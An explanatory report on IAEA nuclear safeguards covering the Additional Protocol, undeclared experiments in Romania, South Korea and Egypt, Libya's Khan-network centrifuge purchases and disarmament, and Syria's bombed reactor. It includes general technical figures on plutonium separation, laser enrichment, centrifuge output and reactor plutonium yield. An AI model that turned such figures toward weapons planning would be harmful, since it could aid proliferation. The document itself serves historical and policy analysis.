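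Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since adopted one. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed by then. Iran signed in 2003 and applied its protocol for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021.

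The whole safeguards system is small. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, and member states add voluntary contributions.

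### Objections

The protocol's most obvious weakness is that states can decline it. Governments that want more privacy can keep the 1972 terms, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that enforcement is up to the participating states. Supporters have tried to discourage refusal. Some exporters require a protocol in return for nuclear cooperation, and the EU describes a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol as the current standard under the NPT. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* adds that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons obliges its members to keep any protocol they had in force when the treaty took effect. None of this has persuaded the main holdouts, and export conditions have little effect on a state that builds its own plants.

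Brazil and Egypt have argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and Egypt also points to Israel, which is outside the NPT. All five nuclear powers have a protocol in force, but China and Russia accepted only measures relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States accepted all the measures in the model protocol, although it can exclude places for national security reasons. Inspecting these countries more thoroughly would reveal little, since the NPT lets them have weapons, but it would share the burden on industry more evenly. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that Committee 24 could not have succeeded without the nuclear powers' concessions.

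Industry worried mainly that inspections would be intrusive. The protocol forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and its managed access rules protect designs. These concessions persuaded Germany and Japan, but critics who want stricter inspections complain that they leave states too many ways to delay. Inspectors cannot go anywhere at any time, and they must give their reasons in a written notice, so the state also learns what to hide.

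Iraq's emptying of the Abu Ghraib site in 1991 suggests how much a delay in access matters. A day would be enough to drive away documents or a few machines, but hardly enough to dismantle an enrichment hall and remove every particle from the building. Short-notice access is therefore a better check on large plants than on small laboratories.

The protocol is weakest at detecting work on the weapon itself. Its equipment lists include no dual-use items or equipment designed for making weapons. A team testing explosive lenses with dummy cores may use no nuclear material, in which case dust samples would not reveal the work. The agency can still ask about such work if it finds a connection to nuclear material. The drafters chose to concentrate on the material because they thought governments would not accept more.

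### Does it deter or detect cheating?

South Korea is the clearest example of the protocol revealing undeclared nuclear work. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, the government disclosed unreported enrichment and plutonium experiments. The new duty to declare research seems to have prompted officials to look for such work, or to admit what they knew. But South Korea was willing to make an accurate declaration, and the experiments were small.

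Evidence that the protocol deters covert programs is harder to find. None of the six states that the Board reported to the Security Council had a protocol in force at the time, but Iraq, Romania and North Korea were reported before the protocol existed. The other three, Libya, Iran and Syria, are too few to show much. States with nothing to hide are also more likely to accept the protocol, so its members would probably have a clean record even if it deterred nobody. Refusal is not good evidence of guilt either, since Argentina and Brazil have refused the protocol and few governments suspect them of building a bomb.

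If the protocol had been in force in the earlier cases, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the undeclared buildings on two hours' notice and taken samples there. Iraq would have had to stop the work, move it or risk exposure. In North Korea, the suspected waste building stood close to the Radiochemical Laboratory, so the agency could probably have requested access without resorting to a special inspection. North Korea might still have refused, but the dispute would have started over an ordinary visit.

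The protocol would have been much less help with the centrifuge site at Rashdiya. Iraq would have had to declare the work there, but it would presumably have lied. Exporters' reports would not have identified the building, and many of the parts Iraq bought for its enrichment program were too ordinary to appear on the protocol's lists. Inspectors would have had the right to go to Rashdiya within a day, but someone would first have had to tell them where it was.

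## Small undeclared experiments in Romania, South Korea and Egypt

Some NPT parties hid nuclear work that stayed at laboratory scale. The IAEA learned of such work in Romania in 1992, and in South Korea and Egypt in 2004. Romania and South Korea had each extracted less than a gram of plutonium, and Egypt had extracted none. The Board of Governors found only Romania in non-compliance, and former officials were still arguing years later about whether that was fair.

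### Romania

Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist ruler until December 1989, secretly pursued nuclear weapons although the country had ratified the NPT in 1970. Little about the program is public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Romania Special Weapons*. In the late 1980s the United States stopped supplying highly enriched fuel for a Romanian research reactor because the uranium might have gone into weapons. The program ended after Ceaușescu's fall.

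In April 1992, during a reorganization of the nuclear research institute at Pitești, staff found two vessels of solution and about 100 milligrams of plutonium outside the institute's material accounting area. On 29 April the new government sent the IAEA a special report and asked for a special inspection, which took place in early May. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces Hans Blix's letter reporting the result. Romanian scientists had separated the plutonium in December 1985, and the old regime had never declared it.

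According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert!* (2015), a study of how the IAEA reports violations, Romania asked the agency to exempt a small quantity of used fuel from safeguards, which the rules allow, and then extracted plutonium from it in a hot cell. Iraq abused the same exemption. The agency has since become more careful about granting it, and inspectors now take samples from hot cells.

The 100 milligrams were one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Blix told the Board that the safeguards system was not designed to detect such small deviations, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. The Board said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected the breach, thanked the new government, and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, thought the Romanians had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu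 further, an aim the report to the Security Council would have served.

### South Korea

South Korea's undeclared work lasted longer and used more material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes unreported work by scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) after the country's safeguards agreement took effect in November 1975.

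Between 1979 and 1981, South Korean scientists tested a chemical method of enrichment on 700 grams of uranium dioxide powder. They hoped to show that it could make reactor fuel containing 3% uranium-235, but reached only 0.72%, barely above the 0.711% in natural uranium.

In the plutonium experiment that followed, South Korean scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium for 82 days between July and December 1981 in a research reactor in Seoul. In April and May 1982 they dissolved it in a hot cell and tried to separate the plutonium. The assembly had held about 0.7 grams of plutonium, some 98% of it plutonium-239, as expected after such a short irradiation. South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the solution it kept. The IAEA judged that the equipment, though rudimentary, could have recovered small amounts of pure plutonium.

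During the 1980s South Korea also produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in two laboratories, about 1.5% of a significant quantity. It later used some of the metal in its laser experiments.

Laser enrichment works because uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colors of light. Operators heat uranium metal until atoms evaporate, tune lasers to strip electrons from the uranium-235 atoms only, and collect the charged atoms on a plate. KAERI first evaporated uranium and measured its light absorption, then in early 2000 used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal as feed for enrichment. It produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10.2% on average, with a peak of 77%. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

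The South Korean government said it had neither known of nor authorized any of the experiments. It said only KAERI's president had approved the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. The agency said it would investigate further. The government's claim is harder to accept for the plutonium work, because the false entries were in South Korea's official reports to the agency. A stock list dated 31 May 1982 placed the fuel assembly in the reactor core, although KAERI had already dissolved it. In September 1983 the state wrote the assembly off as discarded, unirradiated fuel. Officials may have simply passed on what the institute told them, but nobody could check, because South Korea said no operating records of the experiment remained.

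### How the South Korean work came out

The Additional Protocol led to the disclosure of the laser enrichment, but inspectors were already investigating the plutonium. In November 1997 the agency found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium, with plutonium, in samples from the hot cell in Seoul. Routine sampling of hot cells was new, so the agency was cautious about the result and raised it with South Korea only in December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, the agency asked again in December, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004.

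The agency also had questions about KAERI's laser center. It requested voluntary access in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. After the protocol came into force in February 2004, South Korea let inspectors in but would not allow samples until it had submitted its first declaration, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. The government said it discovered in June, while preparing that declaration, that the program had used nuclear material. It told the agency on 23 August.

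The August declaration was still incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the uranium metal production through their own checks, and South Korea described the chemical experiment only after the agency asked about it, citing published information. KAERI had dismantled the metal laboratories in 1994, so the agency could not confirm how much uranium metal they had produced. A sample supposedly from a Korean coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which is not found in natural ore.

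South Korea cooperated fully from August 2004 onward. ElBaradei recalled that it dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for South Korea for 2007.

### Egypt

The Egyptian case began when safeguards staff noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work that Egypt had not reported. Inspectors visited the research center at Inshas, near Cairo, in October 2004, and ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, reported to the Board on 14 February 2005.

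In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department when it investigated South Korea and Egypt, lists the material Egypt had failed to declare: 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some unused fuel rods containing 10% enriched uranium. Egyptian scientists had used some of the rods in undeclared experiments in dissolving fuel. Between 1990 and 2003 they also irradiated small uranium and thorium targets and dissolved them in three laboratories. Irradiating uranium produces plutonium, and irradiating thorium produces uranium-233. Both can fuel a bomb, but Egypt did not separate either one.

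The Arms Control Association reported that Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations and insisted that its work was peaceful. Egypt had considered building nuclear weapons in the 1960s, before the NPT. ElBaradei attributed the failures to sloppiness and poor oversight, and described rooms at Inshas that nobody had opened for a decade. In 2004, Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had told the IAEA that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. This supports the explanation of neglect, though Goldschmidt, who does not accept the lack of authority as an excuse, points out that the IAEA left the Egyptian statement out of the 2005 report.

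Egypt searched its holdings after October 2006 and found further unreported material, including items of depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008 the agency found particles of highly enriched and low-enriched uranium in samples from Inshas. Egypt suggested that they had arrived on contaminated containers for medical or industrial isotopes. The agency could not identify the source, and first told the Board about the particles in its annual safeguards report for 2008. The agency also wrote in that report that the issues from 2005 were "no longer outstanding". Olli Heinonen, who had succeeded Goldschmidt, wrote in November 2010 that the question of the particles was still unresolved.

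### The Board's responses

On 26 November 2004 the Board closed its discussion of South Korea with a statement by its chair. The statement (IAEA, 2004) called the failure to report "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were insignificant and that South Korea had taken corrective action and cooperated actively. The Board handled Egypt in the same way three months later. It adopted no resolution on either state, found neither in non-compliance and referred neither case to the Security Council.

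Goldschmidt argued against this in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He held that failing to declare nuclear material over many years is non-compliance, whatever word the Director General uses for it. The 2004 report on Libya used only the word "breach", yet the Board found Libya in non-compliance. He also didn't think the small quantities or the published papers excused Egypt. Iran's undeclared experiments had used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 30 kilograms of uranium metal, which might also count as small, but the Board had not treated those experiments as trivial. If publication were an excuse, a state could publish a paper on any secret experiment and later call its failure to report the experiment to the agency an oversight.

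Goldschmidt suspected political motives. South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons, and the Board had not yet ruled on Iran, whose violations he considered much more severe. Findlay's account of the debate in Washington partly supports him. State Department officials did not want to put an ally in the same category as Iran. John Bolton, the department's senior arms control official, suggested reporting South Korea, though some suspected he wanted a precedent for Iran.

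Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) notes that the agency reported on Iran and South Korea in the same week of November 2004, and argues that only South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that implied an interest in weapons. The 77% figure cannot support that claim, because it was the peak in a sample that averaged 10%. A laser can enrich a little uranium very highly in a single step, so the peak is much weaker evidence of purpose than the same figure from a centrifuge plant would be.

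The defenders held that the Board has to judge how serious a breach is. Australia told the Board in November 2004 that not every breach amounts to non-compliance, and that the term should cover only those with possible implications for international peace and security. South Korea's experiments had been small and brief, had stopped, and showed no sign of belonging to a larger program. Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, rejected Goldschmidt's approach as rigid, and warned that sending harmless cases to the Security Council would trivialize the finding. Carlson headed Australia's safeguards office at the time. He compared the cases on five factors, and his judgments on these three were:

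| Factor | Romania | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Program with possible weapons-related elements | Planned | No | No |
| Undeclared production of weapons-usable material | Yes | Yes | Yes, but none separated |
| Intention to scale up | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of inspectors | No | No | No |

The last row is too favorable to South Korea, which denied the plutonium experiment in 1999 and kept inspectors out of the laser center for more than a year. Carlson may have counted only its conduct after it confessed.

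Romania's case poses a problem for this defense. Romania had produced a tiny amount of plutonium, reported it voluntarily and corrected the violation at once, so by those criteria it deserved at least as much leniency as South Korea. The difference was Ceaușescu's apparent wish for a bomb. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the finding depend on motive. Acton (2009) objects in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that IAEA inspectors do not and cannot assess motives, and he expects arguments over intent to stall enforcement in ambiguous cases.

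Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the report said otherwise, and to apply this retroactively to South Korea and Egypt "for information purposes only". He accepted that neither case showed military involvement or a policy of concealment. Findlay thought that reopening the two cases resembled double jeopardy and that the Board needed flexibility. But he also wanted the Board to report every case of non-compliance to the Council at least for information, which would have had much the same result in 2004. The Romanian precedent supports both men on reporting for information, since it did Romania no evident harm. Similar letters about South Korea and Egypt would have protected the Board from the charge of favoritism.

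Leniency also had a drawback. Goldschmidt wrote that Iran, in disputing its referral to the Security Council, had sought to exploit the inconsistencies in how the agency reported violations.

### How small a breach inspectors can find

Material accounting would not have caught any of this plutonium. South Korea's 0.7 grams were far below the measurement error of a large plant, and the accounts balanced anyway because the state had recorded the dissolved assembly as waste. Environmental sampling found the experiment fifteen years later from two particles, although it had left less than 40 milligrams of plutonium in solution. The method has no obvious minimum quantity, but it depends on inspectors wiping the right surface and trusting a result based on so little evidence.

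The agency had little chance of finding Romania's plutonium in 1985, before it routinely took environmental samples. It might have found the laser work sooner if South Korea had allowed it to take swipe samples at the center in 2002. In Egypt, published papers revealed experiments missing from the nuclear material accounts, but papers would not have revealed work that scientists were trying to hide.

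Finding very small traces can also lead to investigations that may never reach a conclusion. The South Korean particles matched a real experiment, and the government eventually explained them. The particles at Inshas could have come from secret enrichment, foreign equipment or a contaminated shipping container, and the agency could not tell which from the particles alone.

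## Libya: a purchased program given up

Romania, South Korea and Egypt did their undeclared work mostly with their own scientists. Libya had few scientists but plenty of oil money, so it first tried to buy a finished nuclear weapon and later an enrichment plant to make material for one.

*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how the United States and Britain got Libya to disarm, dates Libya's pursuit of nuclear weapons to 1970, the year after Muammar Qaddafi took power in a coup. Libyan envoys asked China for a bomb that year, then Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Libya paid between $100 million and $500 million toward Pakistan's weapons program in the 1970s and seems to have received little in return beyond some training.

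Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying a research reactor. The reactor was installed at Tajoura, near Tripoli, and IAEA inspectors monitored it under the safeguards agreement that took effect in July 1980.

Libya broke the agreement at Tajoura itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which summarizes the agency's later investigation, reports that scientists irradiated several dozen gram-scale uranium targets in the inspected reactor between 1984 and 1990. They processed some of these in hot cells next door and separated plutonium from two. Libya had not given the agency design information on the hot cells, so inspectors had no routine reason to test them. When they did so in 2004, they still found traces of plutonium.

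In 1982 Libya asked the IAEA for help producing uranium fluorides, which a state needs to enrich uranium. The agency declined, but in 1985 it provided a small training project in fluoride chemistry.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment program, sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of middlemen. When he offered centrifuges to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, the official decided that they were beyond Libya's abilities. A European expert was already helping Libyan technicians build a centrifuge, but they still had no working machine when he left in 1992.

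Libya went back to Khan in 1989 and bought drawings and parts for a simple centrifuge that the IAEA calls the L-1. Libya thought the information was not worth the price. UN sanctions interrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had received some of it.

In 1995 Libya decided to revive the program and renewed its contacts with the network. In September 2000 it received two samples of a more advanced centrifuge, the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 of them, later raising the order to 10,000, along with the pipes, pumps, drives and other equipment to run them. *They Will Laugh at Us* puts the price at $100 million to $200 million, including installation and training, with completion due by June 2003.

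The know-how came from one source, but the network had no factory that could make all this, so middlemen divided the manufacturing among companies elsewhere. The IAEA listed thirteen countries as sources of parts or equipment: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. An export official in any one of these countries might have seen only a shipment of magnets or motors. Libyan engineers trained on three continents, and in another African country they studied a full set of supporting equipment awaiting shipment.

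Much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, and the agency worried about how easily others could copy it.

### What Libya had by 2003

The IAEA's reports on Libya allow a comparison of what Libya wanted with what it got.

| Item | Wanted | Received | State in December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | A first set of test machines | 20 complete, and most parts for 200 more | Test cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, none complete |
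| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples and many parts, but no rotors for the rest | Parts still in their boxes |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | Unused |
| Uranium conversion plant | One that could make hexafluoride | One that could not | Assembled, tested without uranium, then moved |
| Weapon documents | A usable design | Papers on design and manufacture | No sign of any work based on them |

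If Libya had got all 220 L-1 centrifuges running at 1 SWU a year each, the upper figure for Iran's similar machine, it would have needed about 22 years to make enough material for one bomb. The 10,000 L-2s it ordered would have been far more dangerous. Even at the 2 SWU a year that Iraq's test machine achieved, they could have made enough for about four bombs a year.

The L-2 centrifuges had no rotors, the parts that spin. Libya may have planned to make its own, since it had bought a precision workshop, metal-forming machines and 38 tons of the special steel that L-2 rotors require. It is doubtful that its technicians could have done so, because rotors are among the hardest centrifuge parts to make.

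Libya was also short of gas to feed the centrifuges. Two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contain about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, a quarter of what one bomb requires when starting from natural uranium. Libya had imported ore concentrate containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough for hundreds of bombs, but couldn't turn it into gas. In 1995 its scientists asked for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes of hexafluoride a year, but the government never supplied it. A Japanese company supplied the conversion plant without assembly instructions, and the plant sat in storage for more than a decade.

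The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge* cites a Malaysian police report that Libya had obtained enriched uranium gas, which would have shortened its enrichment work. But the IAEA's analysis, completed in the August 2004 update of its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, found that two of the three gas cylinders held natural uranium and the third held depleted uranium.

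The weapon documents arrived in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said it had not checked whether they were genuine, which the agency called surprising for a state spending so much on enrichment. Inspectors visited military workshops, missile plants and universities, and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the parts of a weapon.

### How intelligence services got inside

By 2000, American intelligence knew that the Khan network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. The CIA and Britain's MI6 recruited informants, including Urs Tinner, who worked inside the network. In Casablanca in February 2002, they recorded Khan discussing the centrifuge plant with Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's program.

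They then had to decide when to act. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that moving early would have removed only the visible part of the network and let it grow back. But while they waited, Khan went on delivering to his customers.

The US commission that faulted the intelligence on Iraq was much less critical of the intelligence on Libya. Its *Case Study* of Libya found that the agencies had correctly identified most of the equipment but overestimated what Libya could do with it. In 1999 they thought Libya might have a weapon by 2015. Two years later, after learning about the purchases, they moved the date to 2007, treating buying parts as if it were the same as making them work. Inspections showed that the 2007 date was unrealistic.

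### From the first message to the announcement

On 20 March 2003, the day the Iraq war began, a British intelligence official flew to Washington with a message from Tripoli. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, Libya's foreign intelligence chief, wanted to "clear the air" about illegal weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) uses memoirs and interviews with nine former officials to reconstruct the talks that followed. Tobey had served on the US National Security Council staff.

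The two sides first met in mid-April. Kusa suggested that Libya would give up its weapons, but wanted a gesture of good faith first and did not mention verification. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer leading the American side, refused to offer anything until the United States could check. In September Qaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He said he wanted to "clean the file", denied having such weapons, and objected to the word "inspections", though he might accept "visits".

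Meanwhile the CIA and MI6 learned that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. With German and Italian consent, the ship went to the port of Taranto, where officials removed five large containers on 3 October. The cargo papers described the contents as "used machine parts".

On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans what was in the containers. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment earlier. Within two weeks American and British experts were in Libya, but the Libyans still claimed that the nuclear work was for electricity. On 20 November, at a hotel in England, Kappes handed over a recording of the Casablanca conversation. During the experts' second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a weapons program and showed them the hexafluoride and the weapon documents.

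The last dispute was over the wording of Libya's statement. At a meeting in London on 16 December, the Libyans offered a text that did not mention any banned weapons. They gave way after six hours, but Qaddafi still had to approve. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called him on 18 December and promised a positive response to a clear statement. Libya's foreign minister read one out the next day.

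The IAEA had played no part in any of this. Libya briefed ElBaradei on 20 December.

### Why Qaddafi gave up

Members of the Bush administration credited the use of force for Libya's decision. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Qaddafi had come clean after President Bush showed how dangerous his position was, according to The Washington Times (2004). Vice President Dick Cheney stressed that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The dates do not support Cheney, because the Libyans had shown their visitors the most incriminating documents before the capture. The capture also made Qaddafi hesitate, which is partly why Blair's call was needed.

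The invasion itself may still have mattered. Libya made its approach when an attack on Iraq was imminent, and Kappes believed that the quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan had impressed the Libyans. But fear could also make Qaddafi keep the program. He bought the L-2 plant in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American threats were most believable, and he worried that a confession would give Washington a reason to attack him.

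Others credit sanctions. Ray Takeyh argued for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that containment, sanctions and diplomacy had changed Libya's behavior. By 2003 Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. The UN lifted its sanctions that September, after Libya accepted responsibility for bombing two airliners, including one over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988. The United States kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programs among other reasons, so Libya had something definite to gain by disarming.

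Timing complicates the argument that sanctions led Libya to disarm, because they were already hurting the country in 1995, when it revived the program. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that disarming would have gained Qaddafi nothing until 1998, because the United States wanted him gone. That year Washington and London tied the UN sanctions to the Lockerbie case and left the American ones tied to weapons, so that Libya could settle one dispute at a time. Bruce Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, also regard the shift from changing the regime to changing its policy as crucial. They argue that threats worked only when Washington combined them with diplomacy and limited demands.

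Technical failure is a third explanation. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a program that failed repeatedly over three decades, and the US commission thought the lack of progress might have influenced Qaddafi. Yet Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with Libyan officials, described in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, suggest that the leaders did not think the program had failed. Saif al-Islam and Matuq both believed that Libya had been about five years from a weapon. Other officials told her that it was never much of a program and that Libya had got a good price for it. The first group had reason to make the concession look generous, and the second had reason to defend the deal.

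The US commission called the seizure of the BBC China a critical factor. The seizure came almost seven months after Libya's first approach, so it cannot explain that approach, but it helps explain why Libya eventually told the truth, because the Libyans generally admitted only what their visitors could already prove. Saif al-Islam said that the two governments, by handling the seizure without publicity, had also reassured his father that they were not looking for an excuse to attack.

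Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in a particular explanation. Bush was running for re-election without having found banned weapons in Iraq, and the Libyans resented any suggestion that they had been frightened. Libya had been exploring a deal since the early 1990s, so sanctions and isolation probably best explain why it wanted one. The Iraq war may have sped up the deal, but the published record cannot show by how much. Qaddafi also wanted a guarantee that his regime would survive, but Washington did not give him a formal guarantee. The lack of one seemed more important after NATO helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

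### Removing the program and judging it

In January 2004 an American military aircraft flew out the hexafluoride, the weapon documents and the most important centrifuge parts. A ship took the bulkier equipment in March. The Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* counts more than 4,000 centrifuges among the cargo, but nearly all must have been incomplete sets of parts. The IAEA sealed the sensitive items and kept the right to examine them. Also in March, a container of L-2 parts that officials had missed when they searched the BBC China arrived in Libya. Libya reported it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004).

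The agency still had to check whether Libya had told it everything. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on some centrifuges, and Libya said the particles had come with the equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation. Inspectors can rarely resolve contamination questions this way, because few suppliers will hand over their own parts.

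Libya's first account left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, which the agency learned of only in 2007, from members of his network. In its final report, the agency called some of Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings and others "not inconsistent" with them, meaning that it had too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against it. It applied this weaker phrase to Libya's account of the program as a whole.

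On 10 March 2004 the Board of Governors found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending its corrective actions. In April the Council welcomed Libya's decision to give up its program. Neither body imposed a penalty for more than twenty years of undeclared work. Punishing Libya after it had confessed would have given other governments a reason to stay silent, but the leniency also meant that a state could buy nuclear equipment and, if caught, avoid punishment by giving it up.

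Libya did not disarm completely. After Qaddafi's fall, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared and that the American and British teams had missed.

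## Syria: the bombed reactor and the uranium found in 2026

Israel used its intelligence about Syria to plan an air raid, whereas American and British intelligence services had used theirs about Libya to negotiate. On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished building near Deir ez-Zor, on the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The IAEA had no warning, and Mohamed ElBaradei said it heard about the raid on television, according to Dawn's *IAEA chief hits out at Israel again over Syria attack*. The agency took almost four years to conclude that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and another fifteen to find the fuel.

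### A second Yongbyon

Syria's declared nuclear work was modest. It had a 30-kilowatt research reactor from China and a pilot plant at Homs that purified phosphoric acid and yielded some uranium concentrate as a by-product. The IAEA had helped set up the plant. The secret reactor, also known as Al-Kibar, would have produced at least 25 megawatts of heat, more than eight hundred times as much as the declared one. It was a graphite reactor cooled by gas, like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Reactors of this type make a little under a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, so 300 days of running a year would have produced

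25 MW × 300 days × 0.9 g ≈ 6.8 kg

of plutonium, close to one significant quantity.

The United States said in April 2008 that North Korea had helped build the reactor. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the raid, said Israel had obtained pictures of North Koreans inside it. After Assad's fall, a former director of a Syrian military research center said North Korea had supplied the design and most of the expertise, while Syria provided the site and security. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which collects these accounts, also reports an Israeli journalist's claim that Iran paid for the project. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has established that Iran did so. Assad's government denied any nuclear cooperation with North Korea.

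### How Israel identified it

Syria had added walls and roof sections that disguised the building's shape. Yadlin put Israel's knowledge of the project in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". American officials had suspected nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea for years but did not know what the building was.

The breakthrough came from a Syrian official's computer. According to a 2012 New Yorker article by David Makovsky, Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. In less than an hour they copied his files, including photographs taken inside the reactor building. A book by two Israeli authors describes a different operation, in which agents put spying software on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in July. Both may have happened, but the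 London operation came too late to explain the photographs that the Mossad's chief showed Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose it and apply diplomatic pressure, which Olmert thought would not be enough. Yadlin recalled that Israeli intelligence expected the reactor to start running within about two months. Israel wanted to strike before then because an attack on a running reactor would have released radioactive material beside the Euphrates.

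### One visit to a cleared site

Syria spent the next seven weeks removing the evidence. Satellite pictures that a member state gave the IAEA showed workers recovering equipment from the ruin, partly under covers, before they demolished and buried the rest. They then bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top, according to NTI.

The United States gave the IAEA its information on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the raid. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, on 23 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that swipe samples contained graphite, stainless steel and a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. The agency judged this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution.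 Uranium munitions also normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than the particles did.

The plumbing was harder for Syria to explain. A reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat needs about 600 liters of river water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees. The pumps on the river could supply a reactor of that size, and before the raid a pipe led from the building back to the river downstream. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant five kilometers away, but old satellite images showed no connection to that plant. After the raid, Syria built one and removed sections of the return pipe.

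Purchasing records also contradicted Syria's account. Between 2002 and 2006 its Atomic Energy Commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the raid.

Syria refused to let the inspectors return, or to open three other sites that foreign intelligence had linked to the reactor. It argued that all four were military and so outside its safeguards agreement. The agency replied that comprehensive agreements contain no military exception, and offered arrangements to protect secrets. Syria had no Additional Protocol, and the agency did not ask for a special inspection, although it had done so in North Korea.

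Syria was more forthcoming about a smaller matter, the particles of undeclared uranium that inspectors found at its small Chinese-built reactor in 2008 and 2009. It first gave two explanations that the agency's samples did not support, then admitted to preparing tens of grams of a uranium compound there using uranium concentrate from Homs. It let inspectors into the Homs plant in April 2011, and the agency then treated the question as routine.

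### The 2011 finding

On 24 May 2011 the agency reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof of compliance or breach had never been possible under safeguards, so it had to draw reasonable inferences. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance because of the undeclared construction and the missing design information, grounds that did not require proof that uranium had ever entered the building.

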